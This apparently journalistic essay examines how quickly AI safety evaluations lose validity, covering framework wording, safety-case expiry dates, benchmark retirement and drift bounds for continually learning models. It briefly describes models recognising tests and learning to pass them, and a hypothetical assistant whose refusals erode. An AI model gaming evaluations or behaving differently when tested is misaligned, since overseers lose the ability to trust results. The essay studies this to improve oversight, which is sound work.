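The researchers scored companies' written policies rather than their actions, and a company may test more often than it promises. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. Still, the researchers' criticism of phrases such as "as appropriate" and "may consider" applies to OpenAI's 2026 framework, which promises to update a model's report "as appropriate". The framework also says only that OpenAI "may" run "lighter-touch model evaluations" when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

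Vague wording in developers' safety frameworks matters more now that laws refer to them, because a promise to test "as appropriate" would be very hard to break. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

### Stating the assumptions in advance

Much of the argument about whether a change is material could take place before release. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they found them inadequate. Claims that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability assume, for example, that testers adequately elicited its abilities. Predictions about future models require further assumptions, including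 a sufficient gap between warning signs and danger.

Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so their rule, taken literally, would stop a good deal of AI development now. People who think the present risk is low will see this as a reason to reject the rule, while Barnett and Thiergart would say it shows how little we can conclude from the tests.

A milder version uses the list to decide when a claim lapses. OpenAI already promises to record "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For the model in the timeline, the developer might have listed these conditions on 1 January:

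- The model has no tool that can run code on outside computers.
- Nobody has raised its hacking score by more than ten points with better tools or fine-tuning.
- No known jailbreak gets past the filters in more than 5% of attempts.

The first condition fails on 1 March and the third on 15 June, without any debate about whether a change is material. The developer would then have to withdraw the claim that depended on the failed condition until it had new evidence. The Pentagon's critical intelligence parameters, which could have set a jamming threshold for Excalibur shells, work similarly. Somebody still has to check the conditions, and a developer could choose ones that are unlikely to fail.

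The same idea gives a safety case an expiry date. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026. Anthropic's Risk Report presents its argument about misaligned models as eight claims, followed by a list of limitations. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, the claims that rely on observed good behaviour would need review, but the claims about computer security could stand.

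*The AI Evaluability Gap* suggests setting the date from the speed at which evidence loses its value. A decision stands while confidence in it remains above a threshold τ. If confidence starts at C₀ and decays at a steady rate λ, it reaches the threshold after

t = ln(C₀ / τ) / λ

Suppose confidence starts at 95% and must stay above 80%. If confidence halves every 12 months, λ is ln 2 / 12 per month and the safety case expires after about three months. If it halves every 24 months, the safety case lasts about six months, so a company that tests every six months is in effect assuming a half-life of two years. The paper acknowledges that the formula is only an illustration. Real decay is often sudden, and a published jailbreak can invalidate a safety case in a day. An expiry date is therefore most useful as a backstop for changes that nobody thought to list as reasons to retest.

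### Retiring a test method

Some results become invalid because the test method no longer works. When a developer discovers this, rerunning the test is pointless, and every earlier result that relied on the method comes into doubt. For example, after researchers showed that tests with fixed attacks greatly overstate a defence's strength, it made little sense to rely on other defences' near-zero attack success rates in such tests.

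Kalkar and colleagues want evidence that a method can support the claims people base on it. They point to forensic science, where reviewers assess how well the research supports a technique and under what conditions it works. Under a similar approach, AI evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. This would be uncomfortable for those who run some dangerous-capability tests, but more honest than reporting a score.

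Age is a poor guide to which methods to retire. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks, 29 of which were highly or very highly saturated. The rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. With so few benchmarks, that difference could easily be due to chance, and many of the new ones were already saturated. It would be better to set a rule in advance, such as retiring a test when the differences between the three best models' scores are small enough to be due to chance.

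### Models that keep learning

All these rules assume that the model stays fixed between updates. Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it, so users get the version that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights kept changing as people used it, though it judged in January 2026 that frontier models were still far from learning this way on a large scale. It claims that a frozen model's test stays valid until the next update, which is too generous because attackers and tools improve in the meantime. Continual learning would add a further problem because the model itself would also change after testing.

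The essay imagines a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Users who object when it refuses a request are usually harmless, such as security professionals testing a system or annoyed developers. The assistant gradually learns that giving in after an objection pleases people, so it refuses less often, though nobody has attacked it. It may also pick up hacking skills from legitimate conversations about software flaws. Its training to refuse is stored in the same weights that keep changing, so new learning can overwrite it. An evaluator has no fixed version to certify, because the model soon differs from the one that passed the test.

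One proposal is a drift bound, a limit on how far the model may move from its tested state before it must be evaluated again. Comparing the model with the tested snapshot can catch slow drift that day-to-day comparisons miss. Suppose the share of harmful requests that the model refuses falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, and an alarm sounds after a fall of more than one point. The alarm sounds on day 11 if the developer compares each day with the tested snapshot, but it never sounds if the developer compares each day with the day before, even though refusals fall by 18 points in 180 days. Measuring the change in the weights instead would be easier but less reliable, because a small change in weights can alter behaviour a great deal.

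The essay also suggests detailed logs of what the model learned, separate components for safety behaviour and new learning, and continuous monitoring by regulators. Evaluators would have to report how long they expect a result to hold. Constant testing is risky because a model that learns from every conversation also learns from its tests and may become good at passing them. Developers could keep test conversations out of the learning data, but they would have to mark the tests in a way the model could not detect.

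Evaluators could also check after each update whether the internal features that produce refusals are still present. This could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, but current methods mostly describe fixed models. Until they improve, an evaluator could at best certify the learning procedure and its limits. Malware researchers do something similar when they score a classifier together with its retraining schedule.

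### The case against frequent re-testing

The best evidence that testing can be too frequent comes from Anthropic. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late, and that the extra time had improved the work. It said it was lengthening the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. Frequent, rushed tests could repeatedly give false reassurance. Anthropic had an interest in a lighter schedule, but its explanation is plausible.

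Repeating tests also takes time that evaluators could spend writing better ones. Suppose a full evaluation occupies a team for six weeks. Evaluating every three months takes 46% of the team's time, and evaluating every six months takes 23%. If a change happens at a random moment, the average wait for the next test is half the interval, so the shorter schedule cuts the average wait from three months to six weeks. Testing sooner helps little if the tests are saturated, and the same people would have to write the replacements. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified outside evaluators as small, so hiring more of them would not be a quick solution.

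Delay also hurts developers. Mathur reports that when Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that spent six extra weeks on tests before each release would fall behind rivals that did not, which is an argument for applying the rules to all developers.

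These objections apply mainly to full evaluations on a fixed schedule. Running the same set of questions every week takes little effort, and one such set revealed OpenAI's switch to a new version of GPT-3.5. A developer could use a test like that to decide when a full evaluation is worth six weeks of work. The test would not reveal a better jailbreak or a new tool built by outsiders, so the developer would have to spend some of the time saved looking for those.
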